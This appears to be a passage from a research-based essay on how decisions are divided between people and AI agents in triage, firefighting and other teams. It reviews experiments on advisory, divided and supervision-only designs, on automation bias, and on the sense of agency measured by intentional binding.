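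Whether any of this is a reason to let people decide depends on who bears the consequences. The participants in Owens and colleagues' experiment gave up their own money. If a manager likes to answer her own mail and accepts that it takes longer, nobody has much reason to object. But when a nurse keeps a decision, the consequences fall on her patients. If she gave up 8% to 15% of expected recoveries, as participants did with their earnings, then of 100 patients whom the agent would have saved, between 8 and 15 would die so that she could decide. These experiments don't suggest that nurses would make that trade, but the example shows why a professional's wish to decide, which the triage experts clearly had, can't justify much when the outcome affects someone else.

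The preference can still matter indirectly. If staff refuse to use a more accurate agent because it leaves them no influence, patients don't benefit from its accuracy. A hospital may then do better with a design that people will accept. This is a reason to give people some influence, though not necessarily every decision.

### Deciding in name only

The advisory design has drawbacks too, and van der Waa and colleagues list three. An agent's advice may bias people without their noticing. The agent doesn't reduce their workload, because they still make every decision. And people may ignore its explanations when short of time. The researchers also consider the design unsuitable for any task that needs decisions faster than a person can make them.

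All three problems appeared to some extent when health professionals used it. When the agent's advice agreed with their first opinion, they took this as confirmation. When it disagreed, many changed their decision. The advice came from non-experts, but the professionals assumed it represented what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best."

The explanations were meant to help the professionals judge how far to trust the advice, but most had no time to read them. One said he could disregard them because the agent represented other doctors. His misplaced trust in the advice gave him a reason to skip the information meant to correct it. The professionals also found the task strenuous, although the agent's figures on patients' chances of survival helped most of them cope with the pace.

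Van der Waa and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement. Their study had only seven participants and relied mainly on interviews, so it can't establish how often the advice changed a decision or whether the change was for the worse. All seven believed that their decisions had followed their own values, but they would be expected to believe this even if the advice had influenced them without their noticing.

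A human supervisor may keep the decision in name only. *Behavioural feasible set* borrows the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still approve every decision.

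Whether a person is really deciding becomes clear when she and the agent disagree. Suppose a nurse places 16 patients and would have agreed with the agent about 13 of them without any advice. If she gives way on the other three, she signs all 16 decisions without changing any, and the patients go where the agent would have sent them, only later. To find out whether she was really deciding, a hospital would have to count the disagreements that ended her way. Even this count could mislead, because some disagreements will never arise if she reads the advice before forming a view.

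Defenders of the advisory design can reply that a nurse who usually defers still has a power that the supervisor lacks. She may follow the agent on fifteen patients and refuse on the sixteenth, because his daughter has told her about the ventilator. That one refusal could matter more than all the times she deferred. Deferring can also be sensible if she knows the agent has a good record.

They can add that a designer could fix some of the faults that caused trouble in the triage study. The agent could state whose choices its advice reflects. It could show its reasons in pictures, as several of the professionals suggested, and offer less text when the nurse is busy. It could also withhold its advice until she has entered her own choice. This would make real disagreements visible, but she would need longer for each patient.

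But none of these repairs gives her more time, which the reply depends on. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that people can make a moral decision only if they have enough time, information and awareness of the situation. A doctor choosing a treatment over several days can meet those conditions with an agent as her adviser, but a nurse with a full waiting room often can't unless someone or something else takes the easier patients.

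## The case for dividing the decisions

If 40 patients arrive in an hour and a nurse has to place all of them, she has a minute and a half for each. If an agent places 30, she has six minutes for each of the other ten. She can read their files and speak to their families, and the 30 don't have to wait for her. The divided design aims to combine an agent's speed on routine cases with a person's judgement on the moral ones. This depends on sorting the cases correctly before anyone decides them.

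### How the agent sorts the cases

The process starts with value elicitation, before any patient arrives. In the version that van der Waa and colleagues describe, the agent and the person then go through these steps:

1. The agent assesses the situation, including each patient's condition and the beds left.
2. It judges whether a decision involves moral values or ethical guidelines.
3. It assigns the moral decisions to the person and the ordinary ones to itself.
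4. It explains this allocation and what it intends to do with its own cases.
5. The person accepts the allocation or changes it, and each of them decides the cases they have.

The fourth step calls for two kinds of explanation. The agent can justify an allocation by contrasting the case with an ordinary one, for example by pointing out that two patients need the same bed. The nurse needs this contrast to spot a case that should have come to her. The agent can justify an intended decision by listing the features that most influenced it, which the nurse needs to know to judge whether she can leave the case with the agent.

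### Recognising a moral decision

Van der Waa and colleagues argue that this agent can use a simpler model of human values than the supervision-only agent needs. It has to recognize that a decision could result in a death, but it doesn't have to determine whose life should come first.

A later experiment shows what such a model might look like. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, simulated firefighting robots that divided decisions with a person. Expert firefighters from Rotterdam chose the features that seemed to matter, and 54 people rated how morally sensitive various situations were. From these ratings the researchers derived a formula for each of four decisions. This is the one for sending firefighters into a building to rescue a victim:

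Moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

Suppose the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source. The score is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47 with 40 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left. The formula predicts how morally sensitive people would find the decision, but it doesn't show whether to send anyone in.

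The robot also needs a threshold above which it hands a decision over, and a definition of "moral" doesn't provide one. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values. Every triage decision is moral by that definition, because each one affects someone's health. A robot that handed over every moral decision would therefore pass all 40 patients to the nurse, who would make every decision, as in the advisory design, but without the robot's advice.

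Verhagen and colleagues looked for a threshold by asking the people who rated the situations how comfortable they would be if an agent decided. On average, they became uncomfortable at a score of about 4.2. The researchers then built one agent with a threshold of 3.5 and another with a threshold of 5.0. The first passed 71% of decisions to people and the second 19%. Whoever sets the threshold therefore determines what share of the moral decisions people make, even though the agent allocates each case.

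The claim that recognising a moral decision is easier than making one has a weakness. The agent has to know about every value that might matter, even though it doesn't have to weigh them against one another. If its model contains nothing about patients who refuse treatment, the agent will treat the man whose daughter says he would never accept a ventilator as a routine case. The triage experiment couldn't show whether a simpler model is enough to recognise moral decisions, because the divided agent used the same scores as the supervision-only agent and treated only ties as moral.

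### Other places to draw the line

If designers restrict where an agent may act alone, the agent doesn't have to recognise moral decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest, for example, that armed forces might allow weaponised land robots on open battlefields but ban them in cities, where civilians are more likely to be present. They call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its moral operational design domain. Such a rule is easy to state and to check in advance, but it also forbids harmless actions in cities and allows the robot to act on a battlefield that civilians have just entered.

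A team could also divide decisions by whether they can be reversed. A manager's agent could file messages by itself, since she can move a misfiled one back, but leave deleting messages and sending replies to her. In triage, whether a decision can be reversed may change with the circumstances. A doctor can move a patient from the ward to intensive care only while a bed there is free, so the decision to send a patient to the ward may become irreversible when the last bed is taken.

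An agent could also decide only the cases it is confident about. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that an agent can express its confidence by reporting how many similar past cases it got right. They mean this to help people judge advice, but a designer could use the same figure to divide the work. However, confidence has little to do with moral importance. An agent may be unsure whether a mildly ill patient should spend a night on the ward, and quite sure about sending the severely ill teacher there. The tie rule in the triage experiment resembled a confidence rule, because the agent turned to the professional when two patients had the same score, not when the most was at stake.

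Alternatively, the person can decide what to hand over. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) describes an arrangement for intelligence analysts called phased autonomy. The analyst does the task herself until she chooses to pass it to the agents. After a handover phase, the agents work alone, but she keeps part of her attention on them so that she can take the work back.

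Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, used a version of this in a second triage experiment. Their 21 participants, none from the medical field, chose which patients to give to the agent. With this approach, the person doesn't have to trust the agent to recognise a moral decision, but does have to look at every patient long enough to tell whether the case is easy. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that sorting easy cases from difficult ones in advance may be harder than it seems.

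People can also make requests to change how a machine has proposed to divide the work. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people and a robot assembled tangram puzzles together. All the participants who could tell the robot what they wanted realised that their requests affected who did what. Of the rest, 38% said they couldn't understand how the robot divided the work, and 30% said they had paid no attention to it. Being able to make requests may help people understand the division as well as change it, although the stakes in this task were low.

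Finally, the agent can choose every action itself and ask for approval only when an action is consequential. If people had to approve every action, they would keep all the decisions, but Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that this could overload them until they lose control. Asking less often reduces this risk and the risk that people stop reading what they approve. The agent still has to recognise which actions are consequential, so the recognition problem remains. The person also gets less than she would under the divided design, because she responds to the agent's choice instead of starting from the case.

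### Control before and during the task

These rules can work together. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020) proposed describing teams by patterns, which describe in general terms who does what and how tasks pass from one member to another. Van Diggelen and colleagues later used such patterns to combine prior control with control at the moment of action.

Their example is a drone that searches an area at low altitude when civilians unexpectedly appear. Flying low makes the search more thorough, and flying high protects the civilians' privacy. The team could handle this in several ways:

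- The operator watches the drone's progress, notices the civilians and takes over.
- The drone recognises that the civilians raise a moral question and leaves the decision to the operator.
- The operator forbids low flight over civilians before the mission, and the drone obeys.
- Several people share the decisions made before the mission.
- People set instructions before the mission, and a person also makes a final decision when the time comes to act.

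If the operator forbids low flight in advance, the drone only has to detect civilians, which is simpler than recognising a moral question. But she has to think of civilians before the mission. If she doesn't, only a decision made during the flight can help.

Van Diggelen and colleagues expect that it will usually be best to settle as many moral decisions as possible in advance, while leaving room for last-minute changes. In a hospital, staff could agree beforehand how to treat parents and medical workers during a shortage. The nurse would still decide about the man with the ventilator, because only she has heard what his daughter said.

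Handing a person a decision late does little good if it takes her by surprise. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that suddenly hands full control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver then has the authority to decide but not the time or awareness to do so. The patterns don't specify how much warning a person needs, so the team or its organisation has to work this out. The trial with eight soldiers didn't settle this either, since the researchers had not yet committed to any pattern and deliberately left out those in which robots recognise moral questions.

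### Cases that never reach the person

Suppose 20 of 200 patients raise a moral question and the agent recognises 18 of them. The other two are among the 182 patients it keeps, and nothing marks them as unusual because the agent has classified them as routine. The doctor can take them back, but first she has to find them, and checking all 182 takes about half an hour even at ten seconds per patient.

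Two of the triage professionals thought the agent's explanations took too long to read, and left patients with the agent without checking. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that people may feel in control because they can change the allocation, but lack the time to do so accurately.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked how to measure whether a person catches such cases. Rotterdam's fire department already uses robots in buildings too dangerous for firefighters, but people mostly steer them remotely. The researchers wanted a way to test a more independent robot before anyone relied on it. They held an online discussion of about 90 minutes with five experts on meaningful human control, who had backgrounds in engineering, law, human factors and computer science. They presented six strong statements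 to provoke debate.

Part of the discussion concerned what can happen when the robot keeps a decision:

| Decision the robot keeps | Person takes it back | Person leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| Not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions, and the operator takes back six of them along with nine routine ones. Her hit rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Her true discovery rate, the share of her interventions that were necessary, is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Two of the experts considered the hit rate important for meaningful control and the true discovery rate unimportant, since a person who steps in unnecessarily is still in charge.

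This seems right for a single decision but less so for a whole shift. Each unnecessary intervention takes time, and an operator who makes many of them may miss a decision that matters. The experts all regarded decisions missed because of overload as a sign that control was lacking. They also wanted to know why an operator had been unaware that a decision was sensitive, because lacking the means to notice is different from lacking experience.

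The experts treated control as a matter of degree. They added that a single outcome proves little about how much control people had, because luck and mistakes also affect outcomes.

Verhagen and colleagues then proposed a test based on repeated simulations. The researchers would pause the task at random and ask the operator what was happening and what the robot would do next. They would also record her interventions and interview her afterwards about her misses and her sense of responsibility. The test scores how much control she exercises, how involved she is, how well she understands and can interact with the robot, and whether she understands her moral responsibility. The lowest of these scores becomes the overall score, because a good grasp of the situation does little to help someone who can't intervene in time.

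They recommended keeping the separate scores as well. An overloaded operator might score lower overall than an inexperienced one and still be easier to help, if her only problem is that the robot sends her too many messages.

The focus group was limited because it met only once, one researcher coded the discussion, and nobody tried out a robot. It shows what some specialists would accept as evidence of control, but not whether the divided design provides it.

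The 2025 firefighting experiment tried a version of the test with 72 participants. They scored higher on meaningful control with the agent that passed them more decisions. Participants' lowest score was most often for understanding the agent, in 39% of cases. Only 53% noticed any difference between the two agents, although one gave them almost four times as many decisions as the other. People who don't notice that an agent is making four out of five decisions are unlikely to check whether it should be making them.

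The experiment also tested a remedy. When the agents allocated a decision, they showed some participants the possible good and bad consequences of each option. A second group saw how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score, and a third got no extra information. People who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the agents. With the agent whose threshold was 5.0, they did so increasingly often once sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the rate in the other two groups stayed flat. The rescue with 40 minutes left falls in this range. It scored 4.47, so that agent would have kept that decision, though people on average would have been uncomfortable with this.

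So explaining consequences seems to help people catch cases that the agent should have passed to them. The overall association between the explanations and what people did was weak, though, and the explanations made no significant difference to the scores for meaningful control. The researchers also wrote the consequences themselves in advance. An agent that had to work them out would leave out any it didn't know about, such as the consequence for a patient who had refused ventilators.

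### Two free beds

An agent can also do harm even when it sorts each case correctly by its rule. Suppose two intensive-care beds are free. A severely ill man arrives, and the agent gives him one. The next patient is a woman with average symptoms. She is under 60 and has children, and the doctor favoured both groups on the questionnaire, so her score is 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and she gets the other bed. Half an hour later a second severely ill man arrives, and the agent passes him to the doctor because no bed is left.

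The doctor now faces a moral decision but has almost no way to make it. She might have preferred to keep the second bed for someone sicker than the woman, but the agent never asked her, because the woman qualified and a bed was free. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that sending a moderately ill patient to intensive care may violate triage guidelines, since a seriously ill patient who arrives later may not get a bed.

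The same thing could happen to a doctor who placed every patient herself, because she can't know who will arrive next, but she would see the beds filling up and could hold one back. When the agent and the doctor share the beds, either can take one that the other needs for a later patient. The professionals in the triage study felt that they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because it could fill the intensive-care unit, and most found it hard to keep an overview. This extra monitoring offsets some of the saving in work that justifies dividing the decisions.

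Having fewer options may also affect the person's judgement. In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions available to the overseer of an automated system affected how accurately participants decided and how much moral responsibility they attributed to the overseer. But accuracy is hard to compare between long and short lists of options, because a guess from a short list is more likely to be right.

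Van der Waa and colleagues propose that agents monitor how busy people are and adjust how they collaborate and explain themselves. Some of the professionals suggested adding the survival statistics they had liked in the advisory design to a divided design. The study tested neither idea. Both might help a doctor keep track of the beds, but she would still get the third patient after the agent had filled the beds.

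The agent could instead pass on every decision that would use the last bed. The triage researchers regarded the choice of who gets the last bed as a moral one when they designed the task. Under this rule, the doctor would have decided about the woman while a bed was still free, and could have kept it. Hospital staff could also reserve a bed before the shift for the doctor to fill as she chooses. Neither the triage experiments nor the firefighting experiment tested such a reserve. One drawback is that a severely ill patient might have to wait for the doctor while the reserved bed stood empty.

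## Whether supervisors feel less control and responsibility

A doctor who gets a patient after the last bed is taken has few options but still decides what to do, whereas in the supervision-only design she makes no decisions while the agent works. Van der Waa and colleagues expected people to dislike the supervision-only design and to feel less in control because they might not see what their earlier instructions had changed. They tested all three designs on the same small group of people and asked how each one felt.

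### Three designs in two hours

The experiment took place in the Netherlands in November 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers recruited seven health professionals through personal and professional contacts. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each came alone for about two hours. They read a description of the crisis, along with medical and ethical guidelines based on real Dutch ones. Where the guidelines gave no clear answer or seemed wrong, the professionals could follow their own values.

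Each professional first placed 16 patients without an agent, then 16 more with each of the three designs, always in the same order: advisory, divided, then supervision only. They thought aloud as they worked. After each round with an agent, they filled in questionnaires, and an interviewer asked follow-up questions based on their answers. At the end, they compared the designs. One professional missed the divided round because of a technical fault.

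They found the simulation fairly realistic. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave it an average of 76 both for how well the task matched their own idea of triage and for how well its pressures matched what they would expect in reality. Two of them thought patients arrived too fast.

### How each design felt

When the agent acted as an adviser, the professionals found the work hard but felt sufficiently in control. One liked that the agent did the calculations while "I as a human could make the actual moral decision." On the questionnaire, four of them gave the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" the highest score of 5 and the other three gave it 4, for a published average of 4.58.

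Under the divided design this average was 4.16. Everyone liked being able to overrule the agent's allocation and said it added to their sense of control. However, five professionals said they had trouble keeping an overview of patients and beds, and three stressed that watching the agent while caring for their own patients often put them under so much pressure that they could not exercise proper control. Two others felt no such pressure. They had noticed that the agent followed the values they had given it, so they left it alone and spent the time on their own patients.

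All seven professionals found supervision uncomfortable. Two blamed the pace, and two blamed the lack of an override. One said, "I do not feel part of a team," because the agent left her no role in the decisions. They did not feel responsible for what the agent decided, even though the researchers had told them to be critical because they were answerable for its behaviour. Van der Waa and colleagues published no average for this round but reported that it evoked the least responsibility of the three. Six professionals ranked the design last. The seventh favoured it, but only if the supervisor could overrule the agent.

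Distrust doesn't fully explain this discomfort. Two professionals said the agent had kept to the values from their questionnaires. Three said they trusted it because they understood its reasoning, although one of them didn't always agree with its decisions. Still, none of the seven felt that value elicitation had given them control.

The agent's explanations did not give the professionals much of a role either. Two of the seven rarely opened one, and one of those two complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." The other five read some and found them moderately useful. All seven felt overwhelmed by the agent's speed and said they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.

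Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people feel in control when they can quickly see the effect of what they do. Someone who takes a patient back from the agent sees the result at once, whereas her questionnaire answers take effect later, where she cannot see it. This explanation is plausible, but the supervision round differed from the others in several ways. The professionals could not refuse a decision, made none of their own, and had to follow an agent that was faster than they were. Any of these differences could have produced the same complaints.

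### How much seven people can show

Felt responsibility fell between the advisory and divided designs, but two or three people each lowering their answer by one point would account for the whole difference. With advice, the seven professionals' scores added up to 32, and the six who also took part in the divided round contributed 27 or 28 of that total. In the divided round, those six averaged 4.16, which is a total of 25.

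The fixed order may also have affected the results. The professionals supervised at the end of a long session, after making dozens of decisions themselves, so they may have felt the loss of control more sharply than someone who began by supervising. But they had also had three rounds of practice, which should have made the agent's actions easier to follow. A study that varied the order could have separated these effects.

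The questionnaire is a weak measure of control because none of its eight statements is directly about control. Six are about the professional's own decisions, such as whether she felt uncomfortable with some of those decisions, so they hardly apply to a supervisor who makes none. Only the other two, about responsibility and keeping an overview, clearly fit all three designs. No validated questionnaire existed, so van der Waa and colleagues wrote these statements to start a conversation and relied mainly on the interviews.

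The study's counts of who preferred which design don't fully agree. In one place, three professionals prefer the advisory design and two more want to combine it with the divided one. Elsewhere, five rank the advisory design first, and these could be the same five people. In a third passage, all seven prefer it, although one of them favoured supervision with an override. The counts for the divided design are also inconsistent, since five people struggled to keep an overview and two others felt no pressure, but only six completed that round.

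The rejection of supervision without an override is much clearer, since nobody wanted it. Nobody tried supervision with an override, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the discomfort an override would remove. In the divided design, the professionals valued the power to overrule the agent even when they didn't use it, which hints that an override might help. But they were also deciding about their own patients, which may have mattered more to them than the override.

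### Meaningful control that nobody feels

The result fits awkwardly with van der Waa and colleagues' account of meaningful human control. They propose measuring whether the team follows ethical guidelines, whether it acts on people's moral values, and whether the people in it experience control. A team whose agents take every action can pass all three measures, for example if a person instructs the agents beforehand and then sees that they act as instructed. Several of the triage professionals were in roughly this position. They saw the agent follow their values and still felt no control, so the supervision-only team fell short of the researchers' own standard.

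The questionnaire was arguably a crude form of prior control. Supervisors might feel more control and responsibility if they gave richer instructions and revised them over several rounds, but that would need evidence.

Alternatively, a defender could drop the requirement that people experience control, because people can feel in control without influencing anything. Suppose a hospital gives its supervisor sliders labelled with values, but the sliders aren't connected to anything. The agent happens to share her values and follows the guidelines. She moves the sliders, sees decisions she approves of and feels in control. The team passes all three measures, although she has had no influence on the decisions. The NATO account that van der Waa and colleagues cite would rule this case out, because it requires that people can influence the system. Experienced control may therefore be more useful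 as information about the supervisor than as part of the definition.

### A stopwatch for the feeling of control

Interviews show what people think about their control when asked. Psychologists have also looked for less direct measures of the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action and, through it, an effect in the world. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes the most common of these measures, intentional binding.

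In the original method, a person watches a clock hand, presses a key when she likes and hears a tone shortly afterwards. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. People tend to place the key press a little too late and the tone a little too early. If the real gap is 250 milliseconds and she places the press 20 milliseconds late and the tone 40 milliseconds early, the perceived gap is 190 milliseconds. When the movement is involuntary, the gap tends to seem longer than it was. Many researchers therefore treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Some leave out the clock and ask people to estimate the interval.

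Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used such estimates in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, watched a plane follow its route on a screen. Sometimes another aircraft got in the way, and the system marked it with a red circle. The plane then needed a new heading, and the division of work depended on the level of automation:

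| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | System | System | Person |
| Full automatic control | System | System | System |

After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. They did nine trials at each level. Then they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres.

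Both measures changed at every step. As the system took over more of the work, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues reported the size of these effects as partial eta squared:

Partial eta squared = variation due to automation ÷ (variation due to automation + unexplained variation)

The effect size was .69 for the time estimates and .79 for the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are very large effects, but 13 people are too few to estimate their size very precisely. Experiments that compare people with themselves also tend to produce high values, because they exclude lasting differences between people from the unexplained variation.

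The comparison with full automation has a flaw. Nobody pressed a key at that level, so participants judged the delay from a green light and a sound instead. Since binding depends on a voluntary action, the missing key press alone could have made the delay seem longer. At the other three levels, participants all finished with the same key press, and they still judged the delay to be longer when the system had chosen the heading, and longer again when it had also entered it.

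People may begin to lose the feeling of control while they are still acting. Pressing a button to carry out a system's choice is similar to confirming an agent's proposal, because in both cases the person takes the final action but has done little to shape it. The number of options may also matter. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had many actions to choose from and the least when they had only one. A doctor who gets a patient after the beds are full might likewise feel little control because she has few options left.

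The flight study's results are consistent with the triage interviews, though the two tested different things. Participants in the flight study had no way to instruct the system beforehand, so the results don't show whether prior control could make up for what people lose during the task. The falling ratings were also accurate, since participants did contribute less at each successive level. It is harder to explain why automation made no significant difference to the estimates when the delay was only 750 milliseconds, since other researchers have usually found binding to be stronger at shorter delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the best delay for binding depends on the task.

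### Help that strengthens the feeling

Automation can sometimes strengthen the sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes an experiment by Wen, Yamashita and Asama in which a computer carried out people's correct commands in a pointing task and ignored the wrong ones. People felt more agency than when the computer obeyed every command. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada found that the feeling grew between low and medium levels of automation and declined once the system did more than 90% of the work. Performance kept improving, but people could no longer credit it to themselves. The supervision-only design is at the most automated end of that range.

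Vantrepotte and colleagues then tested whether a system's reliability matters. They analysed results from 34 people who had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. In some trials people chose the direction, and in others the system chose it and they had to press the key it indicated. A sound followed, and they estimated the delay. The system was sometimes worse at the task than the participants, sometimes about as good and sometimes better. In half the trials it also displayed its confidence in its choice.

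Binding was strongest with the least reliable system. On average, people underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds with that system and by 127 with the most reliable one. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more effort into the task when they see that the system's confidence is low, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency.

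Making people follow the system's choice did not weaken binding. When the system displayed its confidence, binding did not depend on who had chosen. When it didn't, binding was stronger for the system's choices (an underestimate of 156 milliseconds) than for people's own (121 milliseconds). This conflicts with the flight study, in which the sense of agency declined as soon as the system chose the heading. The flight task was richer and more like real work, but the dot task had more participants and many more trials, so neither result clearly overrides the other.

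If reliability does have this effect, supervisors may feel less in control of an agent as it improves. Designers would not make a triage agent worse to keep the nurse engaged, but they could instead have the system announce what it is about to do. Vantrepotte and colleagues report that Le Goff and colleagues improved people's sense of agency, their performance and their acceptance of a system in this way.

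### Giving orders instead of acting

None of these experiments closely resembles prior control, because people pressed a key or watched. A supervisor who fills in a questionnaire and leaves the rest to an agent is more like someone who gives orders. *Only giving orders?* (2018) describes two views of how such a person might feel. On the view it calls socially optimistic, the commander feels strong agency and responsibility even if the person who obeys does not. On the pessimistic view, neither feels much, because the commander didn't carry out the act and the person who obeyed didn't choose it.

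The evidence mostly supports the view that supervisors feel less control and responsibility. According to Pagliari and colleagues, people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves, and when they obeyed coercive orders than when they chose freely. In *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014), a leader pressed a button, and a follower responded by pressing another button that produced a tone. The leader showed binding, an indirect measure of agency, for the follower's action but not for the tone. The tone may have come too late, since binding can weaken as the delay grows.

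How responsible people feel may not depend on the same things as how much control they feel. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) reports that commanders and people who merely passed on an order differed in how responsible they felt, but not in their time estimates, a measure of the sense of agency, which the study defines as the feeling of having authored an action. The study links responsibility more closely to how people process the outcome. It had no group that acted directly, so it can't show whether either role reduced agency.

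Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced the person who obeys with a computer. In their second experiment, the 47 participants included in the analysis moved a ghost left or right to collect points. In one condition they pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke the direction they had chosen, and the ghost moved. In the other they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

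Participants showed binding for the computer's spoken response but not for the ghost's movement, whether or not they had chosen its direction. When asked directly, most said that they had caused the ghost to move if they had chosen left or right, but not if they had only pressed the space bar. Didion and colleagues distinguish between the feeling of agency, which comes without reflection, and the judgement of agency, which people form when they think about what happened. When participants had chosen the direction, most had the judgement of agency over the ghost's movement but not the feeling.

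This suggests that prior control might lead a supervisor to see herself as the cause of an agent's decisions if her instructions were specific enough. Limerick and colleagues also cite research in which control over details made no difference to people's sense of agency once they controlled the goal. The triage questionnaire perhaps failed because it offered neither kind of control. The professionals answered questions about groups of patients, then saw an agent place individuals. If a doctor could see that a parent got a bed because of the doctor's answer about families, she might recognise the decision as partly hers. The triage agent's explanations did depend on the supervisor's answers, but they arrived while she was trying to keep up with the next patients.

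The ghost game doesn't show what happens when an instruction turns out badly. Participants who could choose the direction collected points in over 99% of trials, so Didion and colleagues had too few bad outcomes to analyse. A doctor may be more willing to think of herself as the cause when her answers save a patient than when they lead to a patient being sent home and dying.

### Whether the stopwatch works

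Psychologists still disagree about what intentional binding measures. According to *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025), binding typically appears only after voluntary actions, which supports the usual view that it measures the sense of agency, but more recent work suggests that it may reflect the experience of agency only indirectly. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) calls the usual view a mistake. It also argues that an interval seeming too short is not evidence of binding, because people may misjudge short intervals anyway, so researchers have to compare a voluntary action with a suitable baseline.

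This second criticism affects some results more than others. Vantrepotte and colleagues used the raw difference between the estimated and the real interval. Didion and colleagues compared adjusted estimates with zero. The safest conclusion from their comparison is that the first interval seemed shorter, relative to its real length, than the second did. The criticism applies less to the flight study, because it compared levels of automation that ended in the same key press.

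Two experiments from 2026 raise further doubts about binding as a measure of agency. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found no binding in virtual reality at any of three delays. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found similar binding whether people worked with another person or a computer, and concluded that binding mainly reflects how predictable an outcome is. When two people worked together, those who took the lead reported more agency and showed stronger binding, but no comparable link appeared when the partner was a computer.

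If that finding holds, time estimates are least informative about the relationship that matters here. Berberian and colleagues did find that estimates and ratings were closely correlated, averaging −0.84 across the four levels of automation. But automation changed both, so they would have been correlated even if they measured different things. Neither of the 2026 experiments repeated the flight task, and the doubts about binding don't apply to its ratings. The case that people feel less control as a system takes over therefore depends mainly on their ratings. But Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt much the same in all of them.

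### Why the feeling might matter

A nurse's feeling of control matters to the patient only if it changes what the nurse does. Pagliari and colleagues argue that it does, because people who feel powerless when using a system are less willing to accept it, put less effort into the task, and pay less attention to events they don't seem to control. They cite studies in which people with a reduced sense of agency showed weaker brain responses to errors, and others in which people remembered things better when they felt agency over them.

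Wen and colleagues make a similar case about cars that steer and control their own speed but still need a driver to watch the road. A driver who doesn't feel in control of such a car may treat it as if it didn't need a driver. They cite reports of people falling asleep while Tesla's Autopilot was on. They also describe a study in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but drivers still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. It seems that designers can make people look attentive without engaging them mentally.

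The triage professionals appear to fit this account. They weren't motivated to supervise, and van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people who don't feel responsible for an agent won't be motivated to control it. But when asked, the professionals blamed the stressful pace and the loss of overview. A slower agent might have made them better supervisors without giving them any more control.

The driving examples have the same weakness. They show that people disengage when a machine takes over, but not that losing the feeling of control is the cause. Boredom or trust in the machine could also explain it. In 2012 Berberian and colleagues left to future research whether systems that give people a stronger sense of agency also improve performance.

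The link between the sense of agency and acceptance is also uncertain. Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations strengthen the sense of agency, which makes a system more acceptable. In the later dot experiment, by Vantrepotte and two of the same researchers, people showed the strongest binding with the least reliable system but gave it an average usefulness score of only 45, compared with 67 for the most reliable one. They may have felt more in control because they had to work harder, but also resented the extra work.

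### Feeling in control without being in control

People can also feel control they don't have. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds stay the same. They also describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which a participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides while someone behind her reached through the sleeves. When she heard an instruction before each movement, she felt some control over the other person's arms.

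A supervisor who reads what an agent is going to do and then watches it happen is in a somewhat similar position. Knowing the agent's plans in advance may make her feel more in control without giving her more influence. Pagliari and colleagues accept that feelings of control over machines are often illusory. They say that creating such illusions raises ethical problems, which designers would have to weigh against the benefit of keeping an operator engaged. That benefit is doubtful for a supervisor who can't override the agent, since she couldn't act on anything she noticed until the next round. The illusion could even do harm by convincing her that the agent's instructions need no revision.

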